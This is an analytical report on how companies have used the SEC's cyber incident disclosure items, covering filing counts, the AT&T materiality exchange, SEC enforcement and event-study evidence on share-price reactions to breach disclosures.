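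The law firms that counted companies reached similar totals. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) listed 11 companies under Item 1.05 by late March 2024, and Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* listed 15 from April 2024 into 2025, for a total of 26. Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* reported 24 by 5 December 2024.

Totals that include voluntary filings are larger. Debevoise found 34 companies that used Item 8.01 in 2024. Three companies used both items, so its two lists contain 57 companies. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, counted 80 filings on 55 incidents. A third, Paul Hastings, counted 75 disclosures from 48 companies, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (2024). The three firms probably counted mostly the same incidents, with amendments and follow-ups accounting for the higher numbers. Hunton points out that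 some companies disclosed incidents under another item or in quarterly and annual reports, which a count limited to Items 1.05 and 8.01 would miss.

*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the events in 292,984 filings from January 2022 to June 2026. The model labelled 309 filings as cyber incidents, of which 48 used Item 1.05. That item didn't exist for the first two years of the period. Once it did, about a third of the filings labelled as cyber incidents used it. The labels also contain errors. A stronger model checked a sample covering every type of event and judged about 73% of the labels correct.

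If 48 filings were a third of the total since the rule took effect, the total was about 144, or nearly five a month. The remaining 165 or so would date from the two years before, when companies filed about seven a month. Cyber filings would have become rarer under the rule, but Paul Hastings reported a 60% increase in the number of incidents disclosed. Labelling errors or repeated filings about the same incident might explain the contradiction. Until someone resolves it, the filings don't show that the rule made companies report more.

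The latest count, from a May 2026 Debevoise update summarised by ComplianceHub.wiki, is 29 companies under Item 1.05, 50 under Item 8.01 and five under both. If that is right, only three companies joined the Item 1.05 list in almost 17 months, after 26 in the first year. The latest count is second-hand and the two counts may have used different methods, so this is weak evidence that companies have nearly stopped using the item.

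### How Item 1.05 changed its meaning

In the rule's first months, many companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 while stating that the incidents had had no material impact, or that they didn't yet know. Filing was the cautious choice because reporting too readily carried little risk, while a company that waited might later have to explain the delay. But as a result, investors saw incidents reported under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" that the companies had not determined to be material.

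On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to stop doing this. In a statement reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), he encouraged them to use Item 8.01 for incidents they had judged immaterial or had not yet assessed. He wanted the voluntary reports to continue, but argued that investors might otherwise mistake immaterial incidents for material ones and vice versa. A company that reported under Item 8.01 and later found the incident material would still have to file under Item 1.05 within four business days. The statement had no legal force, but Debevoise's figures changed sharply after it.

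| | 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 22 May to 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Companies using Item 8.01 | 6 (from January) | 28 |
| Companies using either, counted once | 23 | 34 |
| Companies using either, per month | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Item 1.05 companies that named a material impact in their first filing | 2 | 5 |

The two periods differ in length, but the overall monthly rate of reporting hardly changed. The monthly rate of Item 1.05 filings fell by more than 60%, mostly because companies moved their announcements to a different heading, so anyone using those filings alone to track serious attacks would have been misled. Smaller companies only became subject to Item 1.05 in mid-June 2024, which should have raised the total, so the steady overall rate could hide a slight decline among other companies.

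Item 1.05 also became a better signal. Two of the 17 companies that used it before the statement named a material impact in their first filing, compared with five of the nine that used it afterwards. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. Cyber risk factors had become a worse signal after the SEC's 2011 guidance.

Item 8.01 filings are now harder to interpret because they come both from companies that investigated an incident and found it immaterial and from companies that haven't decided yet. Gerding reminded the undecided companies that they must still decide without unreasonable delay, but a company that concludes an incident was immaterial doesn't have to announce that conclusion. If no further filing appears, investors can't tell whether the company found the incident immaterial or never decided.

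ComplianceHub.wiki raises the concern that some companies use Item 8.01 to look open while avoiding a formal decision. That may happen, but the record would look the same if most of the incidents really were minor, and some clearly were. In July 2026, for example, the retailer Five Below used Item 8.01 to report that an intruder had tricked their way into one employee's computer and copied files containing no personal information, according to sec-api.io's *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*.

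### Quick reports with little in them

Companies that file under Item 1.05 usually do so quickly. Debevoise found a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an incident and disclosing it, and nearly half of the companies filed within four. The rule gives them longer, because the deadline runs from the date a company decides the incident is material. The mean was higher, at 7.88 business days, because of a few slow cases. AT&T filed about 57 business days after it learned that its call records had been stolen. If Debevoise counted from that date, this one case raised the mean by more than two days.

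These figures leave out companies that took months to conclude they had nothing to report. They also count from detection, so they don't measure how long the intruders had been inside.

Early filings tend to lack detail, because companies learn what an attack cost them long after they learn that it happened. Debevoise's review of the first 100 days found that companies were disclosing incidents faster than they could analyse the financial effects. Only nine of the 26 companies ever reported a material impact, seven in their first filing and two in an amendment. The 26th, the doughnut chain Krispy Kreme, was the first to report material harm to both its operations and its finances, according to JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates*. Paul Hastings found that companies described a material impact for fewer than 10% of disclosed incidents. Its figure is probably lower because it used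 a broader sample, including voluntary filings about incidents that companies considered minor.

Companies were better at describing what they could observe directly. Seventeen of the 26 reported disrupted operations, and in 14 cases the company's own response, such as taking systems offline, caused at least part of the disruption. Twenty reported that someone had accessed or taken data. Six of those described the data in their first filing and nine more did so in an amendment, so five apparently never did. No company disclosed paying a ransom. Six identified a suspected attacker by name or type. One of these six first blamed a foreign state, then had to correct itself because the attacker turned out to be a criminal group.

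That correction is a reason not to demand too much from a first filing. The rule allows gaps if the company fills them later, and half of the 26 companies filed at least one amendment. But amendments don't always supply what was missing. V.F. Corporation, which owns Vans and The North Face, reported an attack on 15 December 2023 without knowing its full scope or likely financial effect. SEC staff asked the company on 5 January for the material impacts, including any on its reputation and relationships with vendors. On 18 January V.F. amended the filing with more about the incident's scope and effects, but according to Debevoise it disclosed no further material impacts.

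BreachRx rated 52% of the filings vague. "Vague" is a matter of judgement, and BreachRx sells incident-response software, so it benefits if companies worry that their reporting is inadequate. Bloomberg Law, which sells no such product, reached a similar view that companies report quickly but give only the bare minimum of detail. Greenberg Traurig found later filings more detailed about affected systems and compromised data, particularly those under Item 1.05. That fits with companies having moved their less serious and less certain incidents to Item 8.01.

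### AT&T and the meaning of "material impact"

Between late May and late July 2024, SEC staff sent 14 letters questioning companies about their Item 1.05 filings. One went to AT&T, which had reported under Item 1.05 the theft of call records from a six-month period in 2022, covering nearly all its wireless customers. Yet AT&T stated that the incident had not materially affected its operations and was not reasonably likely to materially affect its finances.

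Cooley PubCo (2024) quotes the correspondence that followed. The staff asked whether AT&T considered the incident material. If it did, they wanted it to describe every material impact, including any on customer relationships, competitiveness and reputation, and if it didn't, to explain why it hadn't used Item 8.01. AT&T replied that the incident was material because a reasonable shareholder would want to know about a theft on this scale, particularly given the risk to the company's reputation. But it argued that "'material' is broader than 'material impact'", so an incident could be important to investors without being likely to do the company material harm.

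The staff closed the review in August without requiring an amendment. In its closing letter, the SEC (2024) declined to rule on AT&T's position but wrote that it "appears inconsistent" to call an incident material because of reputational risk and then report no material impact on reputation. Other companies probably shared AT&T's reading. Ervine (2024), in *Cyber Incidents*, connects the letter to Gerding's remark that "there seems to be a view" in the market that a material incident could have no material impacts.

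AT&T's distinction is sound in principle. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, a 5% chance of losing $3 billion may well be material to a $10 billion company, but the loss is not "reasonably likely", and Item 1.05 requires companies to describe only impacts that have happened or are reasonably likely to. Such a company could truthfully report a material incident with no material impact to describe. But AT&T's filing left out its actual reason for treating the incident as important, the risk to its reputation, which investors learned about from a letter to the SEC. One sentence about that risk in the original filing would have answered most of the staff's objection.

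Debevoise draws a stricter lesson from the exchange, advising companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material impact. This advice would protect a client from a similar letter, but it is narrower than the rule's test. A company that followed it could report the 5% chance of losing $3 billion under Item 8.01, or not report it at all.

The case also exposes a gap in the four-day deadline, which runs from the day a company decides an incident is material. Item 1.05 doesn't require the company to state that date. In the filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), AT&T stated that the Justice Department had approved delays on 9 May and 5 June and that it was now filing on time. The FBI told KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that AT&T had contacted it before deciding whether the incident was material. If AT&T did meet its deadline, it can't have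 made that decision before 3 May, two weeks after it learned of the hackers' claim, because the filing would then have been due before the first delay was approved. Outsiders have to infer this from the dates of the Justice Department's approvals. When there is no delay, they have no such dates and can't check whether the company met the deadline.

### Enforcement without an Item 1.05 case

No public account describes an SEC case brought under Item 1.05. Debevoise knew of none in February 2025, and ComplianceHub.wiki reported none after the May 2026 update. The SEC's main cyber disclosure cases all concern statements that companies made before the rule existed. Several stem from a 2020 attack in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, which gave them a way into its customers' systems.

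On 22 October 2024 the SEC settled charges of misleading cyber disclosures against four technology companies that had learned the same hackers were in their systems. The settlements doubled the number of cyber disclosure cases the SEC had brought against public companies (Greenberg Traurig, *SEC Files Actions Against 4 Public Companies for Negligent Cybersecurity Disclosures*, 2024). Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000 (SEC announcement reposted by the blogger Dissent in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, 2024). Unisys's penalty, the largest, was about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

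Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* separates the cases by type of fault. Unisys and Check Point described intrusions in generic or hypothetical terms after they knew of real ones. Avaya and Mimecast admitted attacks but left out important details. Avaya, for instance, told investors that the hackers had accessed a limited number of emails, when it knew they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

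The Avaya and Mimecast cases matter more for incident filings, because most of those filings also leave out details. The SEC's two Republican commissioners at the time, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. According to McGuireWoods' *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures* (2024), they worried that companies afraid of being second-guessed might pad their Item 1.05 filings with immaterial detail. Husch Blackwell's *SEC Charges Public Companies with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024) points out that none of the four orders cites the 2023 rule, so the orders are an uncertain guide to how the SEC would apply it.

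In December 2024 the bank Flagstar agreed to pay about $3.5 million for misleading investors about a 2021 attack in which hackers stole customer data. Debevoise reports that the SEC also faulted the bank's internal procedures, which didn't set out how to judge whether an incident was material or who should make that judgement. This part of the case is probably the more useful precedent for Item 1.05, because the SEC can easily check whether a company had a procedure for judging materiality but would struggle to prove that the judgement itself was unreasonable.

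In its most ambitious case, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023 over their statements about the company's security. It also argued that weak cyber defences broke the law on internal accounting controls. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, ruling that accounting controls exist to keep financial information accurate and don't cover cybersecurity in general. He also rejected the claims about SolarWinds' first Form 8-K on the attack because he thought they relied on hindsight. A narrow set of fraud claims about earlier security statements survived, as Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) describes.

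The SEC dropped those claims too on 20 November 2025 and can't bring them again. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and adds that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. A company that lies about its security can therefore still face a fraud claim, but the SEC can't easily use accounting law to punish poor security.

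Recent enforcement suggests that the SEC won't bring a first Item 1.05 case in 2026 or 2027, although ComplianceHub.wiki predicts one. Jenkins (2025) cites research by the consultancy Cornerstone that found SEC actions against public companies fell significantly in the 2025 fiscal year. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* (2026) expects the agency to concentrate on deliberate deception and pay less attention to new legal theories and honest mistakes. A late or thin Item 1.05 filing will usually look like an honest mistake.

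### The banks' petition

In May 2025 a group of banking associations, including the American Bankers Association, petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. They argued that public filings undermine the confidential reports companies make to government agencies, and that the national security delay is too narrow and complicated to use during an attack. They also argued that companies and investors struggle to tell mandatory from voluntary filings, and that criminals use the rule to extort their victims.

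The argument about confidential reporting is strongest for banks, which already report serious incidents to their regulators. Companies in many other industries have no equivalent federal duty until CIRCIA takes effect. Confidential reports also don't reach investors, so they can't serve Item 1.05's stated purpose.

AT&T's experience shows that companies can obtain a delay, but AT&T is a very large telecommunications company that was sharing intelligence with the FBI throughout. A regional bank might find it much harder to get the Attorney General's attention within four business days.

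Gerding's statement reduced the confusion between filings that existed in early 2024, at least for Item 1.05. Repealing the item would remove the only heading that shows investors a company considers an incident serious.

The complaint that the rule helps extortionists has a well-known example. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV announced that it had reported one of its own victims, the lending software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack under Item 1.05. The gang had misread the law. Companies didn't have to comply until the following month, and even then the deadline would have run from when MeridianLink decided the attack was material. But a threat to report a victim can add pressure even if it has no legal basis. Ransomware gangs already threaten to publish stolen data and contact customers, so one well-publicised report to the SEC doesn't show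 that the rule has made extortion more common or more profitable. The threat also no longer works against a company that has already filed.

### The incidents nobody reported

Evidence from before the rule suggests that companies tended to hide their worst attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 3.6% if the company had withheld it and 0.7% if the company had disclosed it. They estimated that managers disclosed an attack only once investors thought it about 40% likely that one had occurred. Part of the larger fall could be investors punishing the concealment itself. The study could also include only withheld attacks that eventually came out, which may differ from those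 that never did.

Item 1.05 made it illegal for a company to conceal an incident it has judged material, but did much less to reduce the temptation to judge an incident immaterial. Nobody knows how many material incidents have gone unreported, so the 26 companies in Debevoise's first-year count could be all of the listed companies that had a material incident or only a tenth of them.

A longer list of attacks would not show how many companies broke the rule. Suppose a researcher searched state breach notices and the websites where ransomware gangs name their victims, and found 200 attacks on listed companies, of which 20 led to an Item 1.05 filing. Some of the other 180 companies may have broken the rule, while others may have lost a few old files and correctly decided that investors wouldn't care. Audit Analytics' comparison of known breaches with SEC filings in 2017 has the same limitation.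 To separate the two groups, the researcher would need each company's internal assessment of what it had lost. The SEC could demand those assessments from a sample of companies that sent breach notices but filed nothing, to get at least a rough rate of under-reporting.

Without such a rate, incident filings are also a poor way to test Item 1C statements. A company with an alert security team and a cautious lawyer will find and report more intrusions, so its filings may make it look less secure than a competitor that was hacked and did not detect it.

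## How share prices reacted to cyber disclosures

Share prices offer a more direct test of whether investors learned anything from the filings, which counting them can't show. Investors who discover that a company is worth less than they thought will sell its shares. But prices move for many other reasons, so researchers use event studies to estimate how much of a price change came from the announcement.

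### How an event study works

Suppose a company files a Form 8-K about a cyberattack, and its share price falls by 2.4% over the three days around the filing. The market rises by 0.5% over the same days. This company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, so a researcher would have expected them to rise by 0.6%. The abnormal return is the difference between the two:

AR = R − βRₘ = −2.4% − (1.2 × 0.5%) = −3.0%

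Here R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's return, and β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. Some studies only subtract the market's return, and others also adjust for how small companies or cheap shares performed on those days.

One company proves little, because its shares might have fallen anyway. Suppose four more companies file, with abnormal returns of 1.0%, −4.0%, 0.0% and −1.5%. The five returns average −1.5%, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 2.06 percentage points. Dividing 2.06 by the square root of five gives a standard error of 0.92 points, which is roughly how far the average could be off by chance. The average is 1.63 standard errors below zero, a t-statistic of −1.63. With five companies, it would have to be about 2.8 standard errors below zero to pass the usual 5% test, so this result could easily be chance. With 50 companies and the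 same average and spread, the t-statistic would be about −5.1, which would be strong evidence that the fall was not chance.

Other company news released around the same time can distort the measured price reaction to a cyber disclosure. Dolphin and colleagues ran an event study on 8-K filings of every kind and dropped any filing that came within one trading day of another from the same company, which reduced their sample from 216,910 filings to 182,174. They don't report price reactions to cyber incidents separately, but the smaller cyber studies would have benefited from the same precaution.

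The reported discovery date can also be wrong. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, found that share sales by company insiders jumped in the ten days before the date companies gave for discovering a breach. They suspect that some companies knew earlier than they admitted. If early selling had already lowered the share price, a study that starts at the filing would miss part of the fall. Debevoise's median of 4.5 business days from detection to disclosure may also be too low if some companies detected incidents earlier than they reported.

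### Older evidence on breach news

Spanos and Angelis reviewed 45 event studies in 2016 and found that about three quarters reported a statistically significant effect on share prices. According to Ostertág and Stanek's *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, the studies came from 37 papers, most of them published before 2011, and the review did not report the size of the effect. The proportion is probably too high, since journals tend to prefer significant results.

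Share price reactions seemed to depend on the type of incident. In 2003 Campbell and colleagues found a clear fall in share prices when attackers had reached confidential data, but no significant fall after other security breaches. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) describes inconsistent later results. Some researchers found losses of 15% to 18% over the following year, many found no significant effect, and a few found that prices rose. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that returns briefly fell and trading briefly increased when companies disclosed their first hack.

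Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that share prices fell more sharply and recovered more strongly after a cyber incident was disclosed on Form 8-K than after one was disclosed in other ways. A formal filing might settle investors' fears faster than a news story. But companies may also have used the form for different kinds of incident, so the channel might not explain the difference.

Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, tested whether the usual result holds with better statistical methods. They used newswire headlines to find 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Over three days, the average abnormal return was −0.74%, close to what earlier researchers had found.

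An ordinary t-test assumes that the companies' returns are independent of each other and no more volatile than usual. Both assumptions may fail after a cyberattack, which can unsettle a whole industry. Maréchal and colleagues could correct for both problems in 126 of the incidents, where the average fall was 0.84%. Allowing for correlation between companies changed the t-statistic from −2.58 to −2.10, which is still statistically significant. When they also allowed for the extra volatility, it was −1.23 and no longer significant. A fall of around 0.8% is still the best estimate, but their data can't rule out zero.

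They did find a larger fall, of about 1.3%, after data breaches. But they tested eleven types of incident, and even if none had any effect, there would be a roughly 43% chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test. The result is more believable than that chance alone suggests, because Campbell and colleagues had found the same pattern more than twenty years earlier. I trust the newer study's figure for health companies less. It is an average loss of 5.2%, which isn't statistically significant. The study's second method gives a gain of 1.4% for health companies, and a large additional loss only when the incident was a data breach.

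### The first studies of Item 1.05 filings

Item 1.05 filings provide a cleaner sample than headlines because they cover incidents that companies thought they had to report, rather than those journalists happened to notice. Two small studies use these filings. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers 54 filings by 36 companies, and Ostertág and Stanek cover 48 filings up to June 2025, so the two samples probably overlap heavily. FGS Global, a communications consultancy, also followed 43 companies that disclosed incidents by the end of September 2024 in *New SEC Cyber Disclosures Met with a Yawn*. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* gives the averages from that study.

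| Source | Sample | Measure | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 54 filings | Share price, from the day before filing to five trading days after | −3.07% |
| Ostertág and Stanek | 48 filings | Share price relative to its sector, five days after filing | −3.12% |
| Ostertág and Stanek | 48 filings | The same, 20 days after filing | −4.20% |
| Intelligize, citing FGS Global | 43 companies | Share price, one day after | −0.7% |
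| Intelligize, citing FGS Global | 43 companies | Share price, one week after | −2.1% |

Block's average has a t-statistic of −2.41, which looks like solid evidence of a fall. The most obvious objection, that Block did not adjust price changes for the market, matters little for the average. Ostertág and Stanek found that after five days prices had fallen 3.09% without adjustment and 3.12% relative to the sector.

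Repeat filings are a bigger problem. Block counted each filing as a separate incident, although 12 of the companies filed twice and three filed three times. Ostertág and Stanek's appendix lists three filings by one of them, the electronics manufacturer Key Tronic, on 10 May, 14 June and 6 August 2024. The file names all carry the date 6 May, so the filings almost certainly concern one attack. If the sample contains only 36 independent incidents, with the same average and spread, the t-statistic shrinks to about −1.97, just short of the usual two-sided threshold for statistical significance.

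A few collapsing companies also pull the averages down. In Ostertág and Stanek's sample, share prices fell an average of 20.4% relative to the sector after four filings by industrial companies, but only about 1.6% after the other 44 filings. Ostertág and Stanek warn about two companies, Meta Materials and iLearningEngines, which went bankrupt soon after their incidents. Meta Materials (no relation to Facebook's owner) was down nearly 62% on the eighth day, for reasons not directly linked to the attack.

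### Small companies and small samples

Block found that companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%. It is reasonable to expect some difference, because an attack that costs $20 million hardly matters to a company worth $50 billion but is serious for one worth $200 million. Fewer journalists also cover small companies, so investors are more likely to first learn of an attack from the filing.

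However, Block sorted the companies by their value when the data was collected, not by their value before they filed. A company worth $2.2 billion that fell to $1.9 billion after its filing would therefore count as small, as would any company that later collapsed, for whatever reason. This exaggerates the gap, by an amount that can't be known without redoing the sort. Maréchal and colleagues excluded companies worth less than $300 million, which may be one reason the average fall they found was smaller.

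The samples are also too small to detect a modest effect. The price changes in Block's sample of 54 filings had a standard deviation of 9.36 percentage points, which gives a standard error of 1.27 points (9.36/√54). An average fall would have to reach about 2.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level (two-sided). The true average fall would have to be about 3.6 points for a sample of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

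If the true average fall is 0.8%, as the headline studies suggest, a sample like Block's would detect it only about one time in ten, and whenever it did, the estimate would be at least three times too large. Reliable detection would take more than 1,000 filings, which would take about 40 years to accumulate at the first year's rate of 26 companies. Measuring price changes over shorter windows would reduce the noise and the number of filings needed, but that number would still be larger than what will be available soon.

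By June 2026, edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures* listed 71 Item 1.05 incidents at 48 companies. Even with that sample, a study could reliably detect only price effects of about 3.1 points or more. The list also casts doubt on the second-hand Debevoise total of 29 companies by May 2026, as does Block's count of 36 by November 2025. Companies therefore probably haven't come close to abandoning Item 1.05.

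Share price reactions varied between companies. V.F. Corporation's shares fell by almost 8% on the day it disclosed that an attack had disrupted online orders in the last shopping week before Christmas, but shares rose at 16 of the 43 companies that FGS Global followed. If the disclosures had no effect, about half would have risen, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

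### Losses that build up later

A study by ISS STOXX and ISS-Corporate found much longer-lasting damage. According to *Cyber Incidents*, a March 2026 summary, Russell 3000 companies that reported significant incidents between 2022 and 2024 lagged the market by nearly 5% on average, and the gap grew over time. Slow declines are harder to attribute to an attack, because more unrelated things happen to a company in a year than in three days. In Ostertág and Stanek's data, the standard deviation more than doubled between day 5 and day 20, and the average fall was larger on day 20 but no longer statistically significant.

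Company accounts avoid some of this noise. Mutallimov and colleagues matched the companies hit in 338 incidents with similar companies in the same industries and compared their quarterly accounts. Two quarters after the incident, the attacked companies' liabilities had grown by about 6.9% relative to the others, and their selling and administrative costs by about 7.1%. The researchers tested many items in the accounts over several quarters, so chance probably explains some of the statistically significant results. The rise in liabilities after data breaches is more convincing because it appeared in every quarter they examined.

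Ransomware victims didn't take on more liabilities, but their operating income fell in the third and fourth quarters after the attack. Operating income showed no lasting fall after data breaches. Share prices seem to have reacted the opposite way. They fell most clearly after data theft, and didn't fall significantly after ransomware in Maréchal and colleagues' sample. Investors may overestimate the cost of stolen data or underestimate the cost of stopped production, but the samples differ and the price evidence is too weak to show whether they do.

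Investors could have expected the costs from the first day, so a six-month delay before they reach the accounts doesn't prove that investors missed them. The costs could also be too small to see in the share price. A company that normally spends $500 million a quarter on selling and administration would spend an extra $35 million at the peak. If the company is worth $10 billion, that is 0.35% of its value, far less than any of the Item 1.05 studies could detect.

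### Annual statements and the missing reaction

Haapamäki and Sihvonen ran an event study on the first Item 1C statements. They excluded companies with very low share prices and annual reports published too close to an earnings announcement, which left 1,204 filings. Since a statement could be good or bad news, they measured the size of the three-day abnormal return and ignored its direction. They also compared trading volume with its usual level.

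Longer, more padded or more specific statements didn't coincide with larger price moves or heavier trading. This held for companies with and without past attacks, and in industries with high and low cyber risk. The estimate for specificity is fairly precise. The published figures imply that two extra details per hundred words went with a typical price move between a third of a percentage point smaller and a quarter of a point larger.

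Every company in the sample had filed an Item 1C statement, so this test compares detailed statements with vague ones. It can't show whether including a statement at all changed how investors reacted to annual reports.

Analysts showed little interest either. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined the question-and-answer sessions of earnings calls at 345 companies and found no significant increase in discussion of cybersecurity at US companies compared with foreign ones. Some foreign companies with US listings have similar disclosure duties, so if any were in the comparison group, the test would understate the rule's effect.

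They also counted downloads of amended annual reports, to see whether readers sought out cyber information when it was filed without the accounts. Only 11 of the 760 amendments added a missing Item 1C. Relative to downloads of the original reports, those 11 were downloaded an estimated 25% more than the other amendments, but the plausible range, from 14% fewer to 82% more, is too wide to support a conclusion in either direction.

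Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that prices may have stayed flat because the statements only confirmed what investors already knew. But apart from incidents already announced, there was little earlier news for the first statements to confirm. Whether or not they read the statements, investors more likely saw little reason to change their valuations, because the statements' length and detail were only weakly related to past attacks.

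Even a very informative statement might move a company's share price too little to detect. Suppose a $10 billion company convinces investors that its new security team has cut the yearly chance of a $200 million loss from 2% to 1%. That saves an expected $2 million a year. If the improvement lasts forever and investors discount future money at 8% a year, it is worth $25 million, or 0.25% of the company's value. Ordinary price movements would usually hide a gain of that size.

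### When investors did respond to the wording

Investors sometimes reacted to cyber disclosures before Item 1C existed. According to *SEC Cybersecurity Guidelines*, relatively few companies changed their risk factors after SEC guidance, and those that added cyber disclosures generally saw their share prices fall significantly. Investors apparently took the new disclosures as a warning. The decision to disclose was itself informative because most companies hadn't done so. Filing Item 1C doesn't give investors that information, because every company has to do it.

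In *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022) studied the next annual report that companies published after a data breach, in 279 cases. Share prices fell when companies cut their discussion of cyber risk, whether or not the breach had been severe, but didn't react significantly when companies expanded it. Investors seem to have expected a breached company to write more, and to have treated a shorter discussion as bad news.

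A company that cuts its cyber discussion might have other troubles in the same report, so the change in wording may not fully explain the share price reaction. The result still makes it harder to argue that investors ignore these texts completely. It also suggests that investors need something to compare a statement with. They could compare a breached company's risk factors with the previous year's, but the first Item 1C statements had no earlier version. Later statements do, so it would be worth repeating Chen and colleagues' test on them.

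A risk disclosure may also affect share prices long after it is published. *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk* reports that the market's reaction to a breach varied with the kind of risk disclosure the company had made beforehand. Investors who have read a credible account of a company's defences might panic less when it is attacked. A study that covers only the days around the annual report would miss this benefit.

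### What a price change can't show

The change in a company's share price after a filing doesn't directly measure what an attack cost. Suppose a $10 billion company is attacked, and rumours lead investors to expect a loss of $300 million. The company's value drops to $9.7 billion. After it files a Form 8-K, investors expect a loss of only $100 million, and its value recovers to $9.9 billion. An event study of the filing would record a gain of about 2%, even though the attack lowered the company's value by $100 million. If the filing had instead confirmed the expected $300 million loss, the price would not have changed.

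A fall in share price can also reflect more than the cost of the attack. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' legal liability, points out that investors may also be reassessing the managers' credibility. The same problem affects the evidence on concealed attacks. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*, Amir and Levi estimate that share prices fell by about 2.6% after outsiders exposed a withheld attack, compared with 3.6% in their 2018 paper with Livne.

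A company's share price can fall after a mandatory filing without the rule having destroyed any value, because the attack had already happened. Without the filing, someone might have bought the shares at too high a price. The rule protects that buyer at the expense of the existing shareholder who would have sold to them. To find out whether investors gained overall, researchers would need to know what companies would have disclosed without the rule, and when. Comparing Item 1.05 filings with voluntary ones wouldn't show this, because companies now report their more serious incidents under Item 1.05 and the less serious ones voluntarily.

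Share prices also leave out harm to anyone who isn't a shareholder. If thieves steal the records of a million patients, who each lose an average of $200 through fraud and wasted time, the total harm is $200 million. If the hospital company is worth $10 billion and pays $20 million for credit monitoring and legal settlements, its shares should fall by about 0.2%. The patients bear most of the cost, which an event study would not measure. If a court later made the company compensate them in full, the share price would fall further even though the patients were better off. Judging whether disclosure protects people like them requires data on what happens to them, such as how many become victims of identity theft.

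## Natural experiments: did breach notification laws change behaviour

States adopted breach notification laws in different years, so researchers can check whether identity theft, breaches or companies' security changed more in states that had just adopted a law than in states without one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects identity theft complaints from every state.

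### How the comparison works

A before-and-after comparison would mislead because identity theft rose and fell nationwide for reasons unrelated to the laws. Comparing states with and without a law in the same year would also mislead, because states differ in age, education and internet use. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* gives the example of Colorado, which adopted a law in 2006, and New Mexico, which had none until 2017.

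| Identity theft reports per 100,000 residents | Colorado | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 92.5 | 83.0 |
| 2007 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Change | −3.5 | +4.5 |

New Mexico's rise of 4.5 is an estimate of what would have happened in Colorado without a law. Colorado would then have had 97 reports per 100,000 residents in 2007. It had 89, so the estimated effect is eight fewer reports:

(89.0 − 92.5) − (87.5 − 83.0) = −8.0

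Two states prove little, since anything else that changed in Colorado that year would look like an effect of the law. Studies of all the states estimate an average effect with an equation of this kind:

Y = state effect + year effect + β × law + error

Y is the outcome in one state in one year, such as the number of identity theft reports. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes. "Law" equals 1 if the state has a breach notification law that year and 0 if it doesn't, so β is the estimated effect of having one.

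### What can spoil it

The method assumes that, without the law, both groups of states would have followed parallel trends. If identity theft was already falling in Colorado and rising in New Mexico, the estimated effect of the law would include a difference in trends that began before it. Researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but that can't guarantee they would have stayed parallel.

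The laws can also affect states that haven't adopted them. A breach notification law protects a state's residents wherever the company is based, so California's law applied to a New York retailer with Californian customers. If the retailer improved its security for everyone, New Yorkers benefited too, and a comparison of the two states would miss part of the effect. But companies don't always extend their standards this way. Kesari cites research by Jens Frankenreiter that found no evidence that US companies complying with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in Europe carried its stricter standards into their privacy policies elsewhere.

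The biggest problem is that a law that forces companies to report breaches also changes how many breaches the public knows about. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year, of which 20 become public. A new law cuts the total to 80, but 48 of them become public. In a neighbouring state without a law, nothing changes. Someone comparing public breaches in the two states would conclude that the law caused 28 extra breaches a year, when it prevented 20.

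A working paper by Nieuwesteeg, cited in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023), found that breach notification laws significantly increased the number of notifications, although companies still reported very few breaches overall.
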